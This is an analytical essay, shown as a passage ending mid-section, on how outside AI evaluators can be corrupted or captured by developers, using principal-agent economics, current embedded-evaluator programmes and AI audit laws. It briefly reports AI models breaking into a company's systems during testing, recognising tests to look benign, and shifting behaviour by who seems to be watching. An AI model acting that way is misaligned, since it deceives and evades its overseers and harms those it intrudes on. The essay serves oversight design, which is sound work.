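# Designing third-party AI evaluation to resist collusion and capture

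## What does an outside evaluator do, and how can it be turned?

In a third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation examines an AI model or the company that built it. The model is usually a frontier model, meaning one that is among the most capable yet built. Much of the work is testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says the outside tests of its own models cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its makers did not intend). The tester tries to get the model to do the dangerous thing and records how far the model gets.

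An evaluator may also test safeguards, such as the filters that block requests for help with a weapon, by attacking them as a criminal would. It may also examine how well the company guards the model against theft, who can overrule a warning, and what happens after an accident. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for evaluators. Its more than one hundred signatories want all of this in scope, including training practices and any serious incident of real-world harm. A recent incident supports their case. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as described in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that a test of the finished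 product could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator and has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

Few of the people who bear the risks of an AI system can inspect it themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many of the relevant details are secret for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. Developers' own assurances have some value, but companies currently "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a talk recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Insurers, investors, government buyers and the public therefore rely on outside evaluators. British and American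 government testers, for example, have found faults that developers then repaired before release. Brundage and colleagues also argue that without a credible check, careful developers are at a disadvantage because careless ones can make the same claims at lower cost.

If customers and regulators act on a favourable report, the report is worth money to the developer, who then has a reason to corrupt it.

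### Three parties

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives an economic model of this arrangement. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In one example, a defence department supervises a contractor for the government. In another, a maître d' supervises a waiter for the restaurant owner. In AI evaluation, the agent is the developer, the supervisor is the evaluator, and the principal is whoever the evaluator is meant to serve, such as a regulator or the public.

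The developer, the evaluator and the principal know different things. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its private tests showed and what went wrong along the way. The evaluator knows what it managed to see, which may not be much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The principal knows what is in the report and, if there is an accident, learns of it afterwards.

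The developer often knows what the evaluator found, because the tests run on its systems and its staff may read the draft. Tirole observes that an agent who knows what the supervisor found can tell whether the supervisor has kept his side of a bargain. The principal, who never saw the evidence, has a hard time telling whether the supervisor has been loyal.

If the principal can see every payment among the three, a flat salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But if the agent can secretly give the supervisor something, a flat salary becomes a weakness. The supervisor earns the same salary whether or not they lie, so a small favour can be enough to persuade them to. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the goods have arrived. Once hidden transfers are possible,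 the principal learns nothing from the engineer, however much he pays. Tirole calls this an extreme case. The formal model below covers how much the developer must pay in less extreme ones.

### Four ways for a report to be wrong

Suppose an evaluator gives a model two hundred attempts to break into a mock company network, and the model succeeds six times. Yet the report concludes that the model poses little risk of this kind. How might that happen?

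The evaluator may have left out the six successes because the developer hinted that next year's contract depended on it, which would be collusion. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, defines collusion as a supervisor and agent coordinating what they tell the principal and being able to make side payments to each other.

Or the evaluator may report the six successes but dismiss them as flukes, not because anyone has paid for that verdict but because two years among the developer's staff have led the evaluator to see the matter as they do. This is capture, a wider condition than collusion, in which an evaluator serves the developer's interest with or without a deal. The usual definition, by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, is quoted in Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* and covers regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public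 interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent or action. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko in a Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving evaluators a desk inside the company is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A firm's control of information can also lead to capture. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator who must report on a firm that only the firm itself can observe. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies "in both degree and kind".

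A third possibility is that the evaluator made an honest error. The model may have noticed that it was being tested and behaved well, so the six break-ins never occurred and the evaluator reported in good faith what it saw. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could look benign throughout testing and act differently once in use.

Finally, the developer may have gamed the test without the evaluator's help, for instance by training the model on the questions the evaluator was going to ask. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that companies may be doing this if every model scores 95% on a benchmark. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes the general habit behind this practice of optimising for a measure and forgetting what it was supposed to measure.

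The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Paying evaluators well so that they resist bribes does not prevent honest mistakes. Yet all four cases look the same to the principal, who has a reassuring report and a dangerous model. An evaluator who buried the six break-ins can also claim to have missed them, which is a plausible excuse because models do hide their abilities.

### What a side payment looks like

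A bribe to an evaluator will seldom be cash. Tirole explains that a cash payment is evidence of a deal if the principal discovers it, whereas other favours are less conspicuous and have innocent explanations. In his account, defence contractors hire the civil servants who used to oversee them, and can always say they did so for the recruits' talent, which is sometimes true.

Job offers are an obvious way to influence evaluators in AI too, because developers and evaluators want the same scarce people. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) invents an evaluator who is offered a job by the developer mid-evaluation, at four times his salary plus shares. The story is satire and isn't evidence that anyone has made such an offer, but it targets a real set of independence rules, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum points to as a model. Bak-Coleman objects that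 AEF-1's check on employment overlooks pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting. A job also differs from a hidden payment in what it reveals, and De Chiara and Schwarz centre their model of regulators and the firms they oversee on this difference.

The prospect of a renewed contract can influence an evaluator without anyone making an offer. An evaluator that depends on fees knows who will decide whether to hire it again, and both sides can go years without mentioning it. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, but when the contracts repeat, each side keeps its word because it wants the arrangement to continue.

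Access is the form of influence most specific to this field. Evaluators cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them in, which developers mostly do voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, told Axios. Granting access costs the developer little money, but the evaluator's reputation, and perhaps its survival, may depend on it. A developer that withdraws access can blame a busy release schedule. Donations can also influence an evaluator, since a donor may own part of a developer. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets such stakes go undisclosed.

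The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to refuse "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". This rule is sound and catches written arrangements, but the favours that matter most are contingent only by mutual understanding. The signatories seem aware of this, because they also ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Threats work in the same way as bribes, because an evaluator compares what follows a harsh report with what follows a soft one, and a developer can tilt that comparison by punishing the harsh report or rewarding the soft one.

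### Hard evidence and judgement

How easily an evaluator can favor the party it evaluates depends on the kind of information it has found. Economists call information hard if its holder can hide it but cannot fake it. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and subjective assessment as an example of its opposite, soft information.

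The logs of the six break-ins record the commands the model issued, the machines' replies and the files it took. They are hard evidence if the principal can compare them with the developer's own server records or run the attempts again on the same version of the model. Without such a check, an evaluator could fake a log, but with one, it cannot produce a convincing log from a model that is unable to break in. A corrupt evaluator can then only leave the logs out, and somebody may still find them.

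"The risk is low" is a judgement, so an evaluator can shade it without stating a falsehood. Reasonable people can disagree about whether six successes in two hundred attempts, or 3%, is low. A real network might have better defences than the mock one, but a determined criminal might make two thousand attempts. An evaluator with a contract to renew may settle on the convenient answer and sincerely believe it.

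Six logs of successful break-ins prove that the model can break in, but it might still have that ability after any number of failed attempts. Reassuring findings therefore tend to depend more on the evaluator's judgement than alarming ones do. This works in the developer's favour, because it wants to buy reassurance.

Much of the evidence about AI is soft for further reasons. Evaluators test a model in one setting and must judge how it will behave in others. This is harder when the model responds to who seems to be testing it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models change their behaviour according to whom they believe they are talking to, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, as Krywko reports, but the reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Evaluators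 also have discretion over how much effort they make. A tester who stops early may miss a problem but has not lied, and nobody will ask why they stopped, because some evaluators now get days where they used to get weeks. Evidence about company practices is softer still, since no log records a company's safety culture. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous evaluation. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

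Baliga proved that a principal can get the truth from a supervisor and an agent even when their information is soft, meaning that neither can prove it, and at the same cost as with hard information. The principal questions both, pays neither if their answers differ, and divides the money so that the pair cannot gain by telling the same lie. The proof assumes that the agent knows everything the supervisor knows and that the principal pays them both. A regulator does not pay an AI developer for its output, so the result is less reassuring for AI evaluation than it may be for a factory.

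### The case of Arthur Andersen

The best-known failure of an outside examiner comes from financial auditing. Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of keeping debts off its books. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. As investigators approached, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, which ended its auditing business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

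The conviction was for the shredding, not for taking payment for a clean opinion, so the affair is safer to cite as capture than as proven collusion. Brundage and colleagues list Enron among the failures that follow when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. That doesn't quite fit Andersen as a whole, since the $52 million from Enron was a small part of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the Houston office and the partners whose careers rested on the account did depend on Enron. The person who signs a false report may gain a good deal from it even when it could ruin the firm.

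### Five designs

Economists have mostly studied the remedies one at a time, and nobody appears to have compared them all for AI evaluation in a single economic model. Incentive pay, either a generous fee or a reward for each hazard reported, gives the evaluator more to lose by hiding a hazard. Redundancy assigns two or more evaluators to the same AI model, so the developer may have to bribe them all. Random assignment prevents the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. Rotation ends each engagement after a fixed term, which leaves little time to repay favours. Checks on the evaluators make it more likely that a hidden finding will be discovered. In a back-check, for example, someone else repeats the inspection to test the first report.

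## Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators today?

As of December 2026, frontier AI companies usually choose their own evaluators, decide what they may examine and for how long, and pay any fee. Over the past year, evaluators have gained deeper access and stronger rights to publish, but most of these depend on agreements with the companies they evaluate.

METR, a non-profit, made an early attempt at deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. These evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety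 commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge at length.

He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

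### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic said on 15 October that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July.

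In the same announcement, Anthropic says an independent evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) records, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator, because it works on the developer's premises with the developer's equipment.

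The rules on what METR may publish about Anthropic have changed quickly. When METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic has no veto and may demand redactions only within categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted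 information. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether a given fact falls into one of the categories, so it could redact more by interpreting them broadly.

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, showed how much a power to redact can matter. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

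Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than it had in the October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other AI developers. That may well be true, since competitors would want to know what makes research faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

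Readers outside the company therefore get a judgement with much of its hard evidence missing. Under such terms, an honest evaluator and a corrupt one could publish the same conclusion, and no outsider could tell them apart by checking the evidence. The evaluator's right to disclose redactions helps, because readers can then see that something was removed, and a developer that hides too much will attract suspicion. But an evaluator in a hidden deal with the developer would not use that right.

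METR did use it, and also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, which had judged the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that an evaluator hosted by a developer can still contradict that developer. But it was a mild test, because METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator reported that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

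Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models as an adversary would, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. These sums are investments, not fees paid by one firm to the other, but they give an idea of how large the business might become.

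Anthropic admits that this is a poor way to fund an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer funding from an industry pool or government, but is paying directly because neither source exists yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A large customer has some reason to want the product's faults found. But both companies also have a commercial relationship to protect, and Anthropic could reward a lenient report with better prices or service on contracts unrelated to evaluation.

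### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

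Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. Its staff have six weeks on site, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for faults such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal to OpenAI, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends equipment and workspace.

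Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take its concerns directly to the committee.

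That committee will receive Transluce's findings in full. The public will receive less, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction makes embedding evaluators less useful for its main purpose, catching problems before a model is finished. The committee would learn of a dangerous result from an unreleased model, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

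The two organisations also plan a larger assessment in early 2027, with broader access on terms they have yet to settle. Starting with a short pilot is reasonable, but it means that Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next. Publishing refusals gives some protection, because OpenAI would have to explain giving less access to an evaluator that had criticised it.

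Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The publication terms, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

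The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also gives the developer control over the use of employees' accounts, which are especially useful evidence of a company's practices. If a manager ignored a warning, the only evidence may be the memory of the employee who gave it. Without OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo could report little more than that the company had declined to confirm something.

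METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is less like an outside evaluator because its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. If the report is right, a developer can afford to buy one of its evaluators.

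Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

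The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under a different and much less demanding document, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

### The White House Accord

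On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
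2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to evaluate, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without those definitions, two developers could meet the same commitment with evaluations of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from formal standards, but her description fits the Accord's one-page text.

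The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and praised the companies for policing themselves. The Accord mentions the possibility of later laws or regulations but creates no penalty for a company that hires a friendly evaluator, or none at all. The evaluator reports to a committee of the developer's own board. That committee may want the truth more than the managers do, since a disaster could ruin the company, but it still serves the company, whose interests differ from the public's wherever other people would bear part of the harm.

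### State, federal and European rules

Several American states have begun to write outside evaluation, usually called an "audit", into law. Illinois has gone furthest in making it compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers in Illinois therefore can't refuse to be evaluated. Since the developer must arrange the audit, it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

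California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Accounts of a companion bill, SB 813, conflict. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, and says it would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the legislation, wrote on 28 October that California had enacted SB 813. The law it describes contains no such protection and provides only for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check developers. The legislature most likely dropped the protection and passed a milder bill under the same number.

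A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A company with an IVO's certificate will have a stronger legal position if it is sued, but not immunity. The more the certificate is worth in court, the more a developer could afford to spend on getting one from an accommodating IVO. Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a state commission to study how to license IVOs, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

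The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would apply a similar scheme nationally. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. An essay in AI Frontiers objects that under such schemes developers would typically select and pay the body that certifies them, and it recommends compulsory insurance instead.

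A licence offers a protection that the company programmes lack. If the state can withdraw it, an evaluator caught hiding a hazard may lose all its clients at once, whereas an unlicensed evaluator may lose only its reputation. How much this deters evaluators depends on how likely they are to be caught. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should. A licensing agency will therefore struggle to tell a corrupt evaluation from a weak one.

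The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and fail to appoint one. The developer chooses the evaluator and reports on the evaluations to the EU's AI Office.

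### The arrangements side by side

In the table, "open" marks a question that the terms and rules described above do not settle.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who can dismiss it? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR bears its own costs; Anthropic supplies free model use | Anthropic | Anthropic, in the view of Gyges | Anthropic; the public, after redactions |
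| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Open | Open |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce bears its own costs; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI | Open; the term is six weeks | A board committee, in full; the public, after redactions and for released models only |
| White House Accord | Open, so in practice the developer | Open | Open, so in practice the developer | Open | A committee of the developer's board |
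| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Open | Open | The public, under rules on publication |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The developer | Open | Open | Open |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Open | Open | Federal overseers |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Open | The developer | Open | The AI Office |

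The public schemes differ from the company programmes mainly in who may evaluate and who receives the report. State approval keeps out unqualified evaluators, but a developer in Connecticut could still pick the most lenient of five approved IVOs, and all five would know it. No arrangement in the table clearly protects an evaluator from dismissal after a harsh report. AI evaluators work on contracts lasting a few weeks or months, without the extensive professional rules that financial auditors have for such cases.

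Practice varies most in how evaluators are paid. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI work without a fee, which removes the most obvious way to influence them. However, somebody else must then pay their staff, and the lack of fees limits how many evaluations they can carry out. Access remains valuable to them even when they are unpaid. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

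## How is the price of a favourable report calculated?

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI and in the new state laws differ in so many ways that a list of their terms does not show which would be hardest to corrupt. Comparing them requires a common measure, and the obvious one is how much money a developer would have to spend to get an evaluator to hide a hazard it had found. If that amount is more than the developer would gain, the developer has no reason to try.

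Economists worked out how to calculate this price for regulated monopolies. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied Tirole's hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent to a government agency that oversees a monopoly, and derived what the agency must earn to stay honest. They published the analysis as a journal article in 1991 and returned to it in their 1993 book on regulation.

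### A monopoly, its regulator and Congress

In this model Congress is the principal, the agency is the supervisor and the firm is the agent. The firm has either an efficient technology or an inefficient one, and it can also cut its costs by working harder. Congress sees the final cost but cannot tell how much of it comes from the technology and how much from the effort. It reimburses the cost and pays the firm something on top. Events then run in this order:

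1. The firm learns which technology it has. The agency investigates, and either finds proof of the technology or finds nothing.
2. Congress, which knows only the odds, announces what it will pay the firm and the agency for each possible report and cost.
3. The firm, which knows what the agency found, may offer it a side payment to keep quiet.
4. The agency reports, the firm produces, and everybody pays what they promised.

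The agency cannot forge evidence, so it can lie only by claiming that a successful search failed. An inefficient firm has no use for a deal with the agency, because it earns nothing extra whatever the agency reports. An efficient firm gains if the agency hides proof of its efficiency. Congress would pay the firm just enough to cover its effort if it saw that proof, but otherwise the firm can pass itself off as inefficient and be paid more. Economists call this extra income a rent, and it is the most the firm would pay the agency to hide the proof.

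Congress must therefore pay the agency more for proof than for an empty report. How much more depends on how well bribes work. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, where λ (lambda) is the waste. Cash exposes both sides to prosecution, for instance, and an official would rather have the money than the same value in dinners. The agency stays honest if

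(1 + λ) × (reward for proof) ≥ the firm's rent.

If λ is 1 and the rent is $10 million, the firm can deliver at most $5 million of benefit, so a reward of $5 million is enough.

The agency can sell only its silence, so only those who gain from keeping Congress uninformed have a reason to pay. Consumers who want plenty of output have no influence in this model, however well they organise, because they are better off when Congress is informed. An uninformed Congress orders less output from an inefficient firm, so residents harmed by the firm's pollution would also pay for silence and therefore have influence. In AI evaluation, the stake V should likewise include the gains of anyone who might add to the developer's offer, such as its investors.

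### Why the principal plans for no bribes

Laffont and Tirole prove that Congress would gain nothing by letting the bribes happen. This result, called the collusion-proofness principle, means that the search for the best design need only cover those in which no deal is profitable.

Suppose the firm spends $8 million of its $10 million rent on favours worth $4 million to the agency, and keeps the other $2 million. Congress can foresee this deal because it knows what everyone stands to gain. It could pay the agency $4 million for the proof and leave the firm $2 million. The agency and the firm would be as well off as under their deal, but Congress would pay $6 million instead of $10 million and would know the truth. The $4 million saving is the difference between what the firm would have spent on the favours and what they were worth to the agency.

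*Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (Tirole, 1992) makes the principle a theme of its survey of the field, but according to the notes in *Lecture on Contract Theory*, it holds only "under some conditions". Under the principle, nobody pays bribes in a well-designed system, so the absence of bribes doesn't show that the threat was imaginary. Laffont and Tirole describe actual collusion as the tip of an iceberg, whose larger part is all the rules that exist to prevent it.

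One condition concerns where the bribe money comes from. Congress funds the firm in this model, so it can take back what the firm would have spent on the agency. The residents would bribe with their own money, so for them the argument works only if raising public money costs less than delivering private bribes. Laffont and Tirole put the hidden cost of American taxes at around 30 cents per dollar raised. If a private group could deliver a dollar of benefit for less than $1.30, Congress might do better to let that group reward the agency.

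An AI developer is like the residents in this respect, because no regulator pays for its models. The principle should still apply if side payments are wasteful. If half of each dollar reaches the evaluator, giving the evaluator a dollar of benefit costs the developer $2, well above $1.30. The principle becomes doubtful once more than about 77 cents of each dollar reaches the evaluator, as might happen with a good job offer.

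### Shrinking the stake

Paying the agency is expensive, so in Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress also makes the agency's silence worth less to the firm. It does this by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs, which reduces the rent the firm earns when the agency stays silent.

In an invented example, cutting unit cost by e dollars takes effort that costs the firm e²/2 million dollars, and an efficient firm's unit cost starts $2 lower than an inefficient firm's. Congress asks an inefficient firm to cut its unit cost by $6 and pays it $18 million for the effort. An efficient firm posing as inefficient reaches the same unit cost with a cut of only $4, which takes $8 million of effort, so it keeps $10 million as rent. If Congress asks for a $4 cut instead, it pays $8 million, the efficient firm spends $2 million on a $2 cut, and the rent falls to $6 million. With λ at 1, the reward that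 keeps the agency honest falls from $5 million to $3 million.

Under this remedy, a firm that really is inefficient works less hard than it should, so its costs stay higher, it produces less and consumers pay more. Congress would accept some of that loss to reduce the firm's rent even if the agency were incorruptible, but it accepts more when the agency might collude with the firm.

The equivalent for AI is to make less depend on any single report. A regulator might let a model with a clean report reach a limited number of users, then widen the release as experience accumulated. The developer would gain less by corrupting the first evaluator, but safe models would reach the public later. Connecticut's certificate instead increases what a developer can gain from a favourable report.

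### The capture threshold

The model applies to AI evaluation once its terms are renamed. The firm's rent becomes V, the value of a favourable report to the developer. The agency's reward becomes r, what the evaluator earns by reporting a hazard and gives up by hiding it. The waste in bribes determines t, the share of each dollar that reaches the evaluator, which equals 1/(1 + λ). Laffont and Tirole's condition is then r/t ≥ V.

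Their Congress never discovers a suppressed finding afterwards. In AI it might, since an accident or a leak could expose the evaluator, and that possibility changes both sides of the bargain. Let p be the chance that the suppression comes to light, L what the evaluator then loses, and F what the developer then pays. An evaluator that accepts a side payment of b dollars gains tb, gives up r, and expects to lose pL. It accepts if

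tb ≥ r + pL,

so the smallest payment that works, the capture threshold, is

B* = (r + pL)/t.

The developer gains V from the report and expects to pay pF in penalties, so it will offer at most V − pF. The design is collusion-proof if B* is greater than V − pF.

F has to include whatever part of V the developer loses when the hazard becomes known, for instance because it must withdraw the model. L has to account for the evaluator's excuse that it missed the hazard, which may keep its loss small even if everyone learns that the hazard was there.

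The formula also shows that a dollar of penalty deters collusion more when it falls on the evaluator than when it falls on the developer. Adding a dollar to F lowers the developer's best offer by p. Adding a dollar to L raises the threshold by p/t, because the developer has to compensate the evaluator for the extra risk and only a fraction t of that compensation reaches the evaluator. If t is one half, a dollar of penalty on the evaluator has twice the effect of a dollar on the developer. However, a small non-profit evaluator may not have much to lose.

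### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has found that a model can break into company networks, and a report without that finding is worth V = $50 million to the developer. Half of any side payment reaches the evaluator as benefit (t = 0.5), and nobody rewards the evaluator for reporting hazards (r = 0). There is a one-in-ten chance that the omission is discovered (p = 0.1). Discovery would cost the evaluator L = $20 million in lost work, but the developer would pay no penalty (F = 0). These numbers are illustrative, and real stakes may be very different.

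The evaluator's expected loss is $2 million, so B* is $2 million divided by 0.5, or $4 million. The developer would pay up to $50 million. The design fails because any price between those two figures would leave both parties better off than an honest report would.

The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. Its last column gives the value at which changing that term alone would make the design hold. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

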